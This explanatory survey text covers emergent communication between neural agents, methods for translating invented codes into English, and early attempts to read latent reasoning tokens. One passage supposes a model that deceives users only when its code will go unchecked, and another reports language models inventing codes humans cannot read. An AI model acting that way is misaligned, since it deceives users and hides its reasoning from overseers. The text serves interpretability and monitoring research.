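The experiments suggest that these programs work more because of limits on the mapping than because of the network's power. Letters must stay in order, words must pair one to one, or a whole space must rotate rigidly. Without such limits, a flexible program can make its output resemble the known language and still get every word wrong. The limits were good ones because, as the researchers already knew, Hebrew and Ugaritic are related and both sets of Wikipedia articles describe the same world.

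The results for Finnish and Greek suggest that even a few poor anchors can help more than a great deal of extra text. This is encouraging for latent reasoning, because researchers can make anchors by giving a model inputs they choose. The vec2vec result is less certain to carry over to latent reasoning, because vec2vec translates between the embeddings of two models trained to represent finished passages of text, whereas a latent token may hold a half-completed calculation that no passage describes.

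## What kinds of code do neural agents invent?

Programs could match Ugaritic with Hebrew because both were human languages, but neural agents that have to cooperate invent codes of their own. These codes usually work well, but most have little of the structure that a decipherer relies on.

### A referential game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set up a simple game for two networks, a sender and a receiver. Each round has four steps:

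1. A program picks two of 463 concepts, such as *cat* and *apple*, takes a photo of each, and marks one photo as the target.
2. The sender gets both photos, with the target first, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols mean nothing at the start.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photos in random order, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both networks score 1. Otherwise both score 0.

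The score is the only guidance the networks get. Each network draws its choice at random from a set of probabilities, and a training method called REINFORCE makes choices that scored well more probable. In its simplest form, it adjusts each network to reduce

loss = −R log p

where *R* is the score and *p* is the probability the network gave to the choice it made. A lost round has *R* = 0 and changes nothing. Suppose the sender happens to use symbol 7 for a cat and the receiver happens to pick the cat. Both networks then become slightly more likely to do the same again, and over thousands of rounds such accidents grow into a code.

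After training, the agents picked the right photo at least 99% of the time in every version of this game. One type of sender used only two of its 100 symbols, which was enough because the receiver only had to choose between two photos. The two symbols seemed to correspond roughly to living and non-living things. Another type, built to compare the two photos feature by feature, used up to 58 symbols. The researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol used most often for each. They found that 46% of concepts belonged to the main category of their group, such as mammals or weapons. That is 27 percentage points more than chance, so the symbols were somewhat related to human categories.

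### Two codes for four objects

A smaller example shows why success says little about structure. Suppose there are four objects, and the sender describes each with two symbols, using only A and B. Here are two codes it might use:

| Object | Regular code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | AA | AA |
| red square | AB | AB |
| blue circle | BA | BB |
| blue square | BB | BA |

In both codes, the first symbol gives the colour. In the regular code, the second symbol gives the shape, but in the irregular code its meaning depends on the first symbol. An A in second place means "circle" after an A and "square" after a B. Linguists call the regular code compositional because the meaning of each message follows from the meanings of its parts.

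Agents with either code identify every object correctly, so the score does not favour the regular one. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, only 8 are regular, and the regular share becomes tiny as the number of colours and shapes grows. Regularity also matters to anyone trying to read the code, because with 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary needs 200 entries for a regular code and 10,000 for a wholly arbitrary one.

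### How tight do the limits have to be?

By 2017, several research groups had reported that agents invented compositional codes without human guidance. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that this happened only under severe restrictions. They used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent, the answerer, saw the object. The other, the questioner, had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knew which two. They exchanged single symbols for two rounds before the questioner guessed. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and solved those almost perfectly in every version of the game.

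The researchers first gave each agent 64 symbols. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as an arbitrary code for the whole object. Both 14-31 and 40-1, for example, meant a filled red triangle. The agents had no agreed code for new objects, and the questioner got only 25.6% of them right.

Next the researchers allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, one for each attribute and one for each value. An English speaker would need the same number of words, but the agents still did not use the symbols as words. The questioner named both attributes with its first symbol, and the answerer spread its reply over the two rounds, so its second symbol meant nothing without the first. The agents did better on new objects than before, but still badly.

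A regular code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and lost its memory after each round. Without memory, it could not tell which round it was in, so it could not spread a reply over two rounds. The questioner came to use X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%, and a person could read any dialogue with a small table.

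A model that reasons in latent tokens does not have these limits, because each token is a long list of numbers and each step can draw on all the earlier ones.

### Symbols that name no object

The agents that seemed to sort photos into living and non-living things were probably doing something else. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game with 100 symbols and tested the trained agents on pairs of random-noise images. The images contained no objects to name, yet the agents picked the right image 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

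Lazaridou and colleagues had also tried to encourage general concepts by showing the sender and receiver different photos of the same things, such as two breeds of dog. Agents trained this way still scored 87% on noise.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the networks represented the photos. For every pair of photos, they measured how similar the sender's two vectors were, and did the same for the receiver's vectors and for the original image data. The sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's but only 0.33 with those in the original data. For example, two photos of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original data and −0.27 in the sender. For photos of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the original data and 0.94 in the sender.

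When the researchers switched which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that a symbol marks the result of a comparison, something like "the one with more of this property", rather than what is in the picture. The researchers could not identify the property.

The noise test is consistent with the earlier statistics. Photos of animals may share some low-level visual feature, and a symbol that tracks this feature would then appear more often with animals. "Living thing" would still be a wrong translation, but nobody could have discovered that from ordinary photos. Like the best controls on decipherments, the test used material on which the proposed reading ought to fail.

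### Long names for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the opposite in a code invented by two networks, where common items tended to get long messages. A speaker network had to identify one of 1,000 items to a listener. Item frequencies were skewed, as word frequencies are in a language, and the most common item came up in 13% of rounds, a thousand times as often as the rarest. The speaker could use up to 30 symbols per message, from an alphabet of 40.

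The agents gave the most common items the longest messages. The average message, weighted by how often each item came up, was 29.4 symbols long. The same calculation gives 3.68 letters for the thousand most common English words and 21.3 for random typing on a 40-key keyboard.

To find the cause, the researchers examined untrained networks. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages. But untrained listeners produced vectors that were further apart for the invented code's long messages than for its shorter ones, which made the long messages easier to tell apart. A human speaker would still favor short words because long ones take effort, but training did not penalize this speaker for extra symbols. When the researchers added a penalty proportional to message length, the average fell to 7.2 symbols, and common items got shorter messages than rare ones. The penalty also made training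 fail more often.

The long messages had patterns that a decipherer would notice. Some symbols were much more common than others, and the speaker often repeated the same symbol several times in a row. But a decipherer who assumed that short messages stood for common things would mistake rare things for common ones.

### Measuring structure

Researchers usually measure how regular a code is by its topographic similarity. The idea is that in a regular code, similar objects should have similar messages. The formula compares every pair of objects *i* and *j*:

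topographic similarity = ρ( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d′(mᵢ, mⱼ) )

Here *d* is the distance between the two objects, for example the number of attributes in which they differ, and *d′* is the distance between their messages, usually the edit distance. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if both distances put the pairs in the same order, near 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

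In the regular code above, the messages for any two objects differ in as many symbols as the objects differ in attributes, so the code's topographic similarity is 1. In the irregular code, the red circle (AA) and the blue square (BA) differ in both attributes, but their messages differ in only one symbol. The red circle and the blue circle (BB) differ only in color, but their messages differ in both symbols. Over all six pairs of objects, the irregular code's topographic similarity is −0.5.

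That score hides the fact that the first symbol always gives the colour. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed a measure that looks at each position in the message separately:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

*L* is the length of the message, and *H(sⱼ)* is the entropy of the symbol in position *j*. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information the symbol gives about an attribute. For each position, *a₁* is the attribute about which the symbol gives the most information, and *a₂* is the attribute with the second most. In the irregular code, the first position scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the average is 0.5.

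The researchers also wrote miniature languages to show what topographic similarity doesn't capture. Two scored 0.75, even though symbols in one had the same meaning wherever they stood, while in the other their meaning depended mostly on position. A third language was perfectly regular by position but scored only 0.82 because it used two symbols for one attribute.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) points out that free word order, synonyms and words with several meanings also lower the score, although human languages have all of these. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) objects that even a high score does not show which symbol stands for which concept. Latent tokens pose a more basic problem, because the formula needs a distance between meanings, and someone has to know in advance which features of a half-finished calculation matter to define one.

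### Do agents need a regular code to describe new things?

Agents can use a code for combinations of attributes they have never seen even if the code is irregular. Chaabouni's team found this in 2020 with a game in which the receiver had to reconstruct every attribute of an object from the message. The agents trained on 90% of the possible combinations, and when there were enough combinations, they were nearly perfect on the rest. Regular codes were generally no better at this than irregular ones. The researchers compared codes within each of 141 versions of the game, and regularity correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only four. In one version, with two attributes of 100 values each, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new combinations had topographic similarities (a measure of regularity) from 0.11 to 0.64.

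The researchers analysed one of these codes, which used three symbols per message, by shuffling symbols between messages. When only the third symbol stayed in place, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. When only the second stayed in place, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but keeping it with either of the others raised accuracy on that other symbol's attribute to 100%. It resolved the ambiguity the other symbol left, and its meaning depended on the symbols beside it. Another code worked just as well on new combinations, but its symbols didn't have separate roles like these. When any one of them was shuffled, the receiver identified both attributes in at most 8% of cases.

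These results also qualify what Kottur and colleagues found. Their agents may have failed on new objects partly because 64 objects are too few to learn from. In the larger games, a big vocabulary did not reduce accuracy on new combinations, but it did not make the codes easy to read either.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that regular structure reliably emerges, but that the usual measures miss it because the codes vary as human languages do, for example by having synonyms. Regularity correlated strongly with success on new combinations early in training, but the correlation disappeared once the codes were regular enough to work reliably. This may explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who examined only agents that had finished training, found so little correlation. If the paper is right, a reader who could identify the synonyms might find these codes easier to read than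 their scores suggest, though knowing the synonyms would not make the tie-breaker symbol any simpler.

### Information sent and information used

A message can carry information that its receiver ignores. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had two agents play games in which each chose an action and a table gave the payoff for every combination of actions. The table changed every round, and both agents could see it and exchange messages before acting.

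The messages looked useful. The researchers measured the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

This quantity, called speaker consistency, is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. In the smallest games it was 0.202, and one agent seemed to be announcing its moves. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. No agent could benefit from the original messages, yet speaker consistency was still 0.198.

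The messages were a side effect of how the researchers built the agents. The same layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. Training made those layers separate situations that called for different actions, so the message varied with the action. This happened even when the researchers left the message output untrained. When they used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

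Lowe's team distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. To test for listening, the team kept the game fixed, substituted each possible message in turn, and recorded the receiver's action probabilities. The message made practically no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The receiver could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table alone.

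Correlations can also miss real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs in that round, so over many rounds the second agent may choose each action equally often after every message. The messages and replies then look unrelated, although the second agent uses every message. Deleting the messages is also a poor test, because a network that never received blank input in training may fail on it for that reason alone.

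In the referential game with photos, success proves that the receiver uses the symbol, since it has no other information about which photo is the target. Latent tokens are more like the messages in Lowe's games, because the model still has access to the question. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, finds the result of 3 × 4 in a latent token. The model may have computed that result again elsewhere and never used the copy in the token. To find out, the researcher has to change the token and check whether the answer changes as expected.

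### What makes codes more regular?

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, proved that compositional codes can arise spontaneously when noise in the channel sometimes corrupts symbols. They confirmed this in experiments for a limited range of noise levels. They also proved that noise is not enough without suitable biases in the data and the training.

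The four-object codes suggest one reason noise might help. The receiver gets one attribute wrong if the channel changes one symbol of the regular code, but both wrong if it changes the first symbol of the irregular code. Agents that earn partial credit would therefore do better with the regular code.

Agents can also cope with noise in other ways. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), speakers learned to send redundant information. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which the receiver could signal that it had not understood. The agents did better on new inputs, but their codes became less compositional.

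Having to teach new learners can also push a code towards regularity. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, wrote a regular code for objects with eight shapes and four colours, made 100 irregular versions by shuffling its messages, and taught the codes to untrained listeners, which learned the regular one much faster. Chaabouni's team found the same with codes that agents had invented. The correlation between regularity and learning speed was as high as 0.87 when the new receiver had the same design as the old one, and 0.35 when it had a simpler design. But Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, constructed tasks for which agents learned irregular codes just as fast or faster.

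Ease of learning can shape a code only if new agents have to learn it. The framework in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) therefore passes the code from one generation of agents to the next. Learning pressure alone would favour using one message for everything, because that is very easy to learn. Compositional structure needs both this pressure and the need to tell things apart, according to earlier work summarised in *From Signals to Structure* (2026).

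Larger groups are a less reliable remedy. Sociolinguists have often observed that languages with more speakers are more regular, but Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, note that simulations had not consistently reproduced this. In their experiments, larger groups developed more structured codes only when the agents learned at different speeds. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports a stronger effect from dividing up what the agents see. When four agents each saw a different part of a sequence of frames, the codes were compositional in all 80 runs, compared with 54% of runs for two agents. A single sender with as many possible messages as the four combined developed a compositional code in 7 of 20 runs.

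Agents are also more likely to share a code when each one both speaks and listens. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained groups of ten agents on photos of celebrities until they succeeded 95% of the time. When every agent both spoke and listened, two agents used the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and half only listened, the figure was 16%, because the listeners had learned each speaker's private code. On a different set of images, groups of 1,000 agents that both spoke and listened still agreed 92% of the time.

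Few of these pressures apply to latent reasoning in a model such as Coconut. The same network produces and reads each latent token, so the code doesn't have to be learned by new agents or shared with a second one.

A code may be unreadable to people even when agents that have never met can understand it. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had agents communicate by drawing straight strokes, then paired agents from groups that had never met. With handwritten digits as the targets, success rose from 23% for agents that had trained alone to 90% for agents from groups of 256. Guessing would give 10%. The drawings from larger groups resembled the targets more closely by Kim's measurements, but still looked highly abstract to people.

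The shared symbols for celebrities are not much easier to put into words. Toquebiau and colleagues compared them with descriptions people had written for the photos. One symbol tended to go with smiling, young, blond faces, and another with grey-haired men who were not young. English has no single word for either combination, and a phrase listing the features would be true of the photos only on average.

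## Can an invented code be translated into English?

Researchers have translated invented codes well enough for a listener to pick out the right colour or bird. In those experiments, they knew what game the agents were playing and had records of people playing it. With less information, they have produced fluent English that often gets the subject of a message right but the details wrong.

### Two messages with the same meaning

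One of the games in *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) is a driving game. Two agents each have to drive a car to a goal without colliding, and neither can see the other. At every step, each agent sends the other a vector of 64 numbers. Their success at the game doesn't show whether they are reporting their coordinates or only announcing when they enter and leave an intersection.

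An ordinary translation program learns from parallel texts, and there are none for a code that no person has used. Researchers could put a person and an agent in the same situation and pair their messages, but the two may choose to communicate different things. In slides for a talk, Andreas and colleagues gave the example of a difficult equation. People asked about it answer "not sure", while a speaker who can check it answers "yes". Pairing messages by situation would therefore translate "yes" as "not sure".

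They proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let *s* be the speaker's situation, *c* what the listener can see, and *z* the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief is

β(s) = p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σₛ′ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

Here *p(z | s)* is the probability that the speaker sends *z* in situation *s*, and *p(s, c)* is how often that situation and that view occur together. The formula works equally well for a vector and for an English phrase. To compare the two, the program calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs they produce:

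D(β ‖ β′) = Σₛ β(s) log [β(s) / β′(s)]

This measure is zero when the beliefs are identical and increases the more they differ. The program averages it over the contexts in which the two messages are likely to occur. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest average.

Suppose the other car is equally likely to be crossing the intersection or waiting. Its agent sends a certain vector 80% of the time when crossing and 20% of the time when waiting, so a listener who receives it should be 80% sure that the car is crossing. Human drivers say "hello" 60% of the time in either case. They say "going" 40% of the time when crossing and 10% when waiting. "Hello" is the most common human message in the situations where the agent sends its vector, so a conventional translation program would choose it. But "hello" leaves the listener only 50% sure that the car is crossing, while "going" makes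 the listener 80% sure, as the vector does. "Going" is therefore the better translation, even though people say it less often.

A real game has too many possible situations to add up, so the program estimates the divergence from random samples. It then scores every phrase on a fixed list. For the bird game, the list was the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions, so the method could only choose from these phrases and not write a new sentence.

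### Belief or action?

We could also define a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do. Andreas and colleagues showed that the two definitions can give opposite translations. For example, a game might have three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon and a small one with many sides. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many". The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small.

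If the speaker means the hexagon, "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief. It leaves two equally likely shapes, including the hexagon, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. Yet "few" is the only word that guarantees the right action, because the one shape with few sides is also large. A translator designed only to produce the right lever action would therefore have to say "few", which is false.

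The researchers chose belief because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the divergence is at most *D*, a listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. A standard inequality limits the difference between the two beliefs to √(D/2), and expected reward cannot change by more than that difference. The proof applies this limit twice, from the original belief to the translated one and back.

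A divergence of 0.005 therefore means a loss of at most 0.1. For "many" in the lever game, the formula gives 1.18, which guarantees nothing because no one can lose more than 1. The limit is useful only when the list of phrases contains a close match. It also assumes a game with one message and one action, and a listener who always chooses the best action given the message.

### The results in 2017

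For the driving game, the team paid pairs of online workers 25 cents each to play and recorded 382 games, in which messages could be up to three words long. The other games were referential games with two candidates, either colours or photos of birds, for which people had already written descriptions.

The main test was whether a listener could tell, from the translated message, which of two situations the speaker was in. The listener was a simple model of a person, fitted to the human data. It agreed with real people's judgements 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results reported in *Translating Neuralese*:

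| Game | Agent's message, translated by belief | Agent's message, translated conventionally | Human's own message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 86% | 72% | 83% |
| Birds | 75% | 57% | 77% |
| Driving | 57% | 45% | 77% |

For colours, the listener did slightly better with translated messages than with human ones. The agents had apparently found a better way to tell two colours apart, and the translation preserved it. The program's best translations of one message were "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and of another, "olive", "puke" and "pea".

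The driving result is much weaker, only seven percentage points better than guessing. Driving messages come in sequence and may be about positions, plans or both. Few of the workers' short phrases would have matched them closely.

In the other direction, the agents identified 73% of colours and 60% of birds from English translated into their code, compared with 100% and 95% from their own messages.

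The team also replayed recorded human drives alongside an agent that received translations of the human's messages. The agent and the human both reached their goals in 67% of games, compared with 64% when phrases were translated at random. The success rate is therefore almost useless for judging the translator.

### What the method needs

Translation by belief requires a game that both agents and people play, and transcripts of people playing it. Researchers also need to know how often each situation arises in the game, and they need access to the agent's message policy, which gives the probability that the agent sends each message in each situation.

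The list of situations limits which differences in meaning the method can detect. An online post, *Reflections on Neuralese*, points out that the method suits cooperative agents. A model asked for secure code might reason either "I'll write this code faithfully" or "I'll deceive the user while writing it", and the translator would give both messages the same meaning. This follows from the formula if the model sends the two messages equally often in every situation on the list. If the model deceives only when nobody will check the code, the beliefs would differ only if the researcher's list separated situations where the code will be checked from those where it won't.

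Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, tried to decode messages without the transcripts or the message policy. In their game, a speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends one message to a listener, which then walks to the goal. An observer sees the message and the moves, but not the goal or the starting square. Suppose the listener moves right twice and then up. If it wastes no moves, the goal cannot be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. More journeys after the same message rule out more squares.

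A neural network trained on this principle found the exact goal for 12 of the 25 messages on a five-by-five grid. It was one step off for 12 others and two steps off for the last. The network needed information about the rules of the game and how an efficient player moves. Cope and McBurney supplied this by using one policy both to produce the journeys and to interpret them. They also assigned the messages themselves, one per goal, so the code was simpler than most that agents invent.

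### Translation from two separate piles of text

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used no messages paired with English translations and no record of which image each message described. Two of the team, Orr Paradise and Shafi Goldwasser, had earlier worked on a theory of translation motivated by whale communication.

Their agents played a referential game with photos from COCO, a collection of about 118,000 everyday scenes, each with five captions written by people. The sender saw one photo and sent six symbols from a set of 64. The receiver had to find that photo among ten. The researchers chose the other nine photos, called distractors, in four ways. For a photo of a giraffe, the distractors might be random photos, photos of other giraffes, photos of other animals such as cows, or photos from nine different categories.

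The translator was a language model already trained on English. The team then trained it on two separate collections, one of messages and one of captions, using two tasks. In the first, the model repaired text with missing or out-of-order words. In the second, called back-translation, it translated a sentence into the other language and back, and was rewarded for recovering the original.

Back-translation alone cannot determine what the messages mean. A program could turn every message about sheep into a sentence about buses, and every sentence about buses back into a message about sheep, and still complete the round trip perfectly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the same kind of limit for programs that put activations into words: a high reconstruction score does not guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. Levy's messages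 can be matched to the right English because both collections describe the same photos. If sheep are in 2% of the photos, messages about sheep and captions about sheep should be about equally common. The researchers never paired the texts, but the shared photos still linked them, much as shared subject matter did for programs that matched words from Wikipedia.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each translation with whichever of the photo's five captions it resembled most. They also scored the translations with CLIP, which rates how well a sentence fits an image.

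| Source of the text | Correct photo among ten | BLEU | Image match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, random distractors | 80% | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| Agents, same category | 71% | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| Agents, same broad group | 77% | 6.1 | 0.18 |
| Agents, different categories | 78% | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Chinese captions | – | 5.7 | – |

Captions written by people had an image match of 0.29, so the best translations were less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human score.

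Translations from the code got a higher BLEU score than translations from Chinese, but this is weak evidence that the code was more like English. The Chinese collection had only about 30,000 captions, and real captions contain more detail than six symbols. The comparison is more useful for testing the method, because anyone who knows Chinese can check the output. For example, the program translated a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field."

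When the distractors came from the same broad group, the agents sent the most varied messages, but the translations were the worst. Levy and colleagues had expected these harder games to produce more detailed codes that were easier to translate. Codes in which each symbol or position stood for a single attribute also tended to get lower scores, although they should be easier for a human to read. Only three codes were translated for each kind of game, so these patterns could easily change in a larger study.

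### Where the details come from

In one game, the message "44, 53, 53, 53, 53, 53" was translated as "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches a human caption word for word. The message "55, 53, 53, 53, 53, 53", which differs only in the first symbol, was translated as a sentence about a herd of sheep grazing on "a lush green field". The description of a lush field also appears with the elephants, and is evidently a stock phrase from the captions.

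The messages carried too little information to supply all the details in a translation that reads like a caption, so the program had to add many of them. In the game with the best translations, the messages had an average entropy of about 7.7 bits, equivalent to a choice between roughly 200 equally likely messages. That may be enough to indicate a bathroom, a tennis match or a bus, but the captions average more than ten words and draw on a vocabulary of 28,000.

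Some of the added details are wrong. The program described a red and white double-decker bus as blue and white, and a dog on a bed as a child. It described a table with a laptop and a second monitor as having "a laptop and a mouse". The researchers suggest that the translator had learned how long captions usually are and kept adding words after it had translated the whole message. They picked their printed examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical ones are probably worse. A reader who saw only the English couldn't tell that the photo contained sheep but no elephants.

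The agents also brought in human knowledge, because their image-processing network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos that people had sorted into categories. The codes may follow human categories partly because the agents started with them. Agents that learned to see from scratch might invent codes that are much harder to translate.

The untrained agents were the main control. Their near-zero score shows that the program didn't produce good matches from the captions alone. But it doesn't show how well a fluent, wrong translation would score. Any plausible caption will share common phrases, such as "a man standing in", with the captions of unrelated photos. A BLEU score of 0.07 is so low that the program probably wasn't writing normal captions from the untrained agents' messages. Those messages were also much more varied than the trained agents' messages, with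 an entropy of about 14 bits, so the program had few repeated patterns to learn from.

A stricter control would keep the trained agents' messages but score each translation against the captions of a different photo. That score would come from general knowledge of captions, so the translations would show evidence of meaning only to the extent that they scored higher against the correct photo's captions.

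Success at the game cannot replace this control. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a code can be optimal for picking a target from several candidates even if the inputs that share a message have nothing in common. For example, the sender could give every photo an arbitrary number that the receiver also knows. The receiver picks the candidate with the number it was sent, and is correct unless two candidates share that number. One number might cover a sheep, a bridge and a sandwich, and no English phrase would translate it. By contrast, Ben Zion and colleagues proved that in games where the receiver has to reconstruct the input, every optimal code groups similar inputs together, provided the receiver is flexible enough.

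Levy's team found that their agents' codes lay somewhere in between. In a separate test, they used photos that each showed one kind of object and examined which photos shared a message. For 23% of messages, more than nine-tenths of the photos came from one broad group, such as animals, while for a third of messages, no group made up more than half. Many messages therefore had a subject that English could express, so the better translations probably reflect real content, but a reader would still need to know which messages had such a subject.

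*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* tentatively proposes a larger version of this approach, in which a language model would learn from a mix of agents' messages and human text. More human text would make the output more fluent, but could also give the model more material for inventing details. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) has the more modest goal of extracting patterns that link messages to features of the input. These patterns may leave much of a message unexplained, but the method doesn't have to fill the gaps to produce a sentence.

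### Translation with the answers supplied

If the lack of paired examples were the only difficulty, a program that had them should translate a simple code almost perfectly. The 2025 UniReps project *Neural Babel* tested this on a very small language. Each scene had five objects that differed in colour, shape and outline, and a rule such as "red and circle" or "not blue" selected some of them. A speaker agent saw the objects and the selection, then sent a vector of 12 numbers. A listener agent used the vector to decide whether each object belonged to the selection, and was right 99.6% of the time.

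The translator learned from more than 1.3 million vectors, each paired with the rule behind it. For each vector, it had to produce up to three words from a vocabulary of 13, including a blank. On new examples it got the exact rule 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among the 72 possible rules but low for a code that worked so well.

Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because the speaker never saw the rule. If the only red object was also the only circle, the speaker could not tell whether the rule was "red" or "circle". But accepting any rule that selected the same objects raised accuracy only to 43%. A bigger problem was that the translator predicted each word separately, and only 61% of its outputs were valid rules. Of the valid ones, 71% selected the right objects. A better translator might therefore be much more accurate with the same vectors.

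The vectors were also less clearly separated than words. On a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction, two vectors for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.91, and two vectors for different rules had 0.87. Nearly all the vectors shared a large component, and subtracting the average vector reduced these figures to 0.25 and −0.07. Vectors for the same rule still differed considerably, probably because they also carried information about the particular scene.

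*Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (2025) tested translation in the other direction, from English instructions into the symbols an agent had developed for regions of its environment. Language models generally succeeded, but here too, translation got worse as the agent divided the space more finely.

### A new code for every training run

Even a good dictionary may work for only one pair of agents. Levy and colleagues trained the same kind of agents several times from different random starting points, and trained a separate translator for each run's code. How well a photo's message translated in one run had almost no correlation with how well the same photo's message translated in another. The researchers concluded that every run had produced its own code. This evidence is indirect, since the translators could also have made different mistakes.

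In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested this by pairing agents from different training runs. A simulated aircraft could see which of four sectors contained a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. The aircraft could send the vehicle one of four symbols at each step. After 25 training runs, vehicles succeeded 98% of the time with the aircraft they had trained with and 14% of the time with an aircraft from another run.

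Kim notes that symbols are nearly interchangeable, so many codes are equally good and separate groups of agents have no reason to settle on the same one. If that were the only reason their codes differ, a table of substitutions would make one run's code readable to another's agents. Chauhan and Bera looked for such a table for each of the 600 ordered pairs of runs. Their best relabelling closed at most 23% of the gap in success, and even a deliberately scrambled one closed about 9%.

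The codes seem to have differed both in their symbols and in what they expressed, like two languages that divide up the world differently. Within a run, a symbol carried information about both the sector and the direction the vehicle needed to steer. A simple decoder fitted to one run identified the sector correctly 54% of the time, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common one. On other runs it was right 27% of the time, or 42% after relabelling.

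These agents learned their codes from scratch, with only four symbols. The text embeddings that vec2vec translated came from models trained on large amounts of human writing, which may be why the embeddings had enough in common to align. Where codes are as private as Chauhan and Bera's, an overseer would have to build a new dictionary after every training run.

However, learning a new code can be quick if the learner can watch it in use. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of current language models treat an imaginary alien. One model saw the symptoms and could act, and the other had the list of treatments. Every character they sent used up time. When time was short and the models could discuss their performance between rounds, they developed compressed codes that the researchers describe as incomprehensible to humans.

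The team then replaced one agent with a newcomer that could see the earlier messages and the actions that went with them, but not the discussions in which the agents had agreed on their terms. Newcomers still learned the codes, even those based on weaker models that had failed to invent a code themselves. They had the kind of evidence that Cope and McBurney's observer used, but they also knew English, from which the codes had developed, and could ask their partners what a term meant. They were more likely to ask about terms whose meaning did not follow from their parts, and they asked less often when they had seen more of the earlier rounds.

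## Has anyone read the latent tokens of a reasoning model?

Researchers have read parts of the latent tokens. In small models that do elementary arithmetic, they can often find the results of intermediate steps there, in roughly the order a person would write them down. These models began as ordinary language models and still have an output layer that turns vectors into words, so researchers did not have to build a dictionary first, unlike the translators of invented codes. It is less certain that the models use these results, and on some tasks the latent tokens make almost no difference to the answer.

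The models in this work have between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. Most learned a single task, usually school arithmetic or puzzles about made-up categories, and most learned it from written solutions. None is a leading general-purpose model.

### The output layer as a dictionary

The simplest method is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. A latent reasoning model feeds its final vector back without turning it into a word, but a researcher can still score the vector against every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show what the model would probably have written if it had been producing text.

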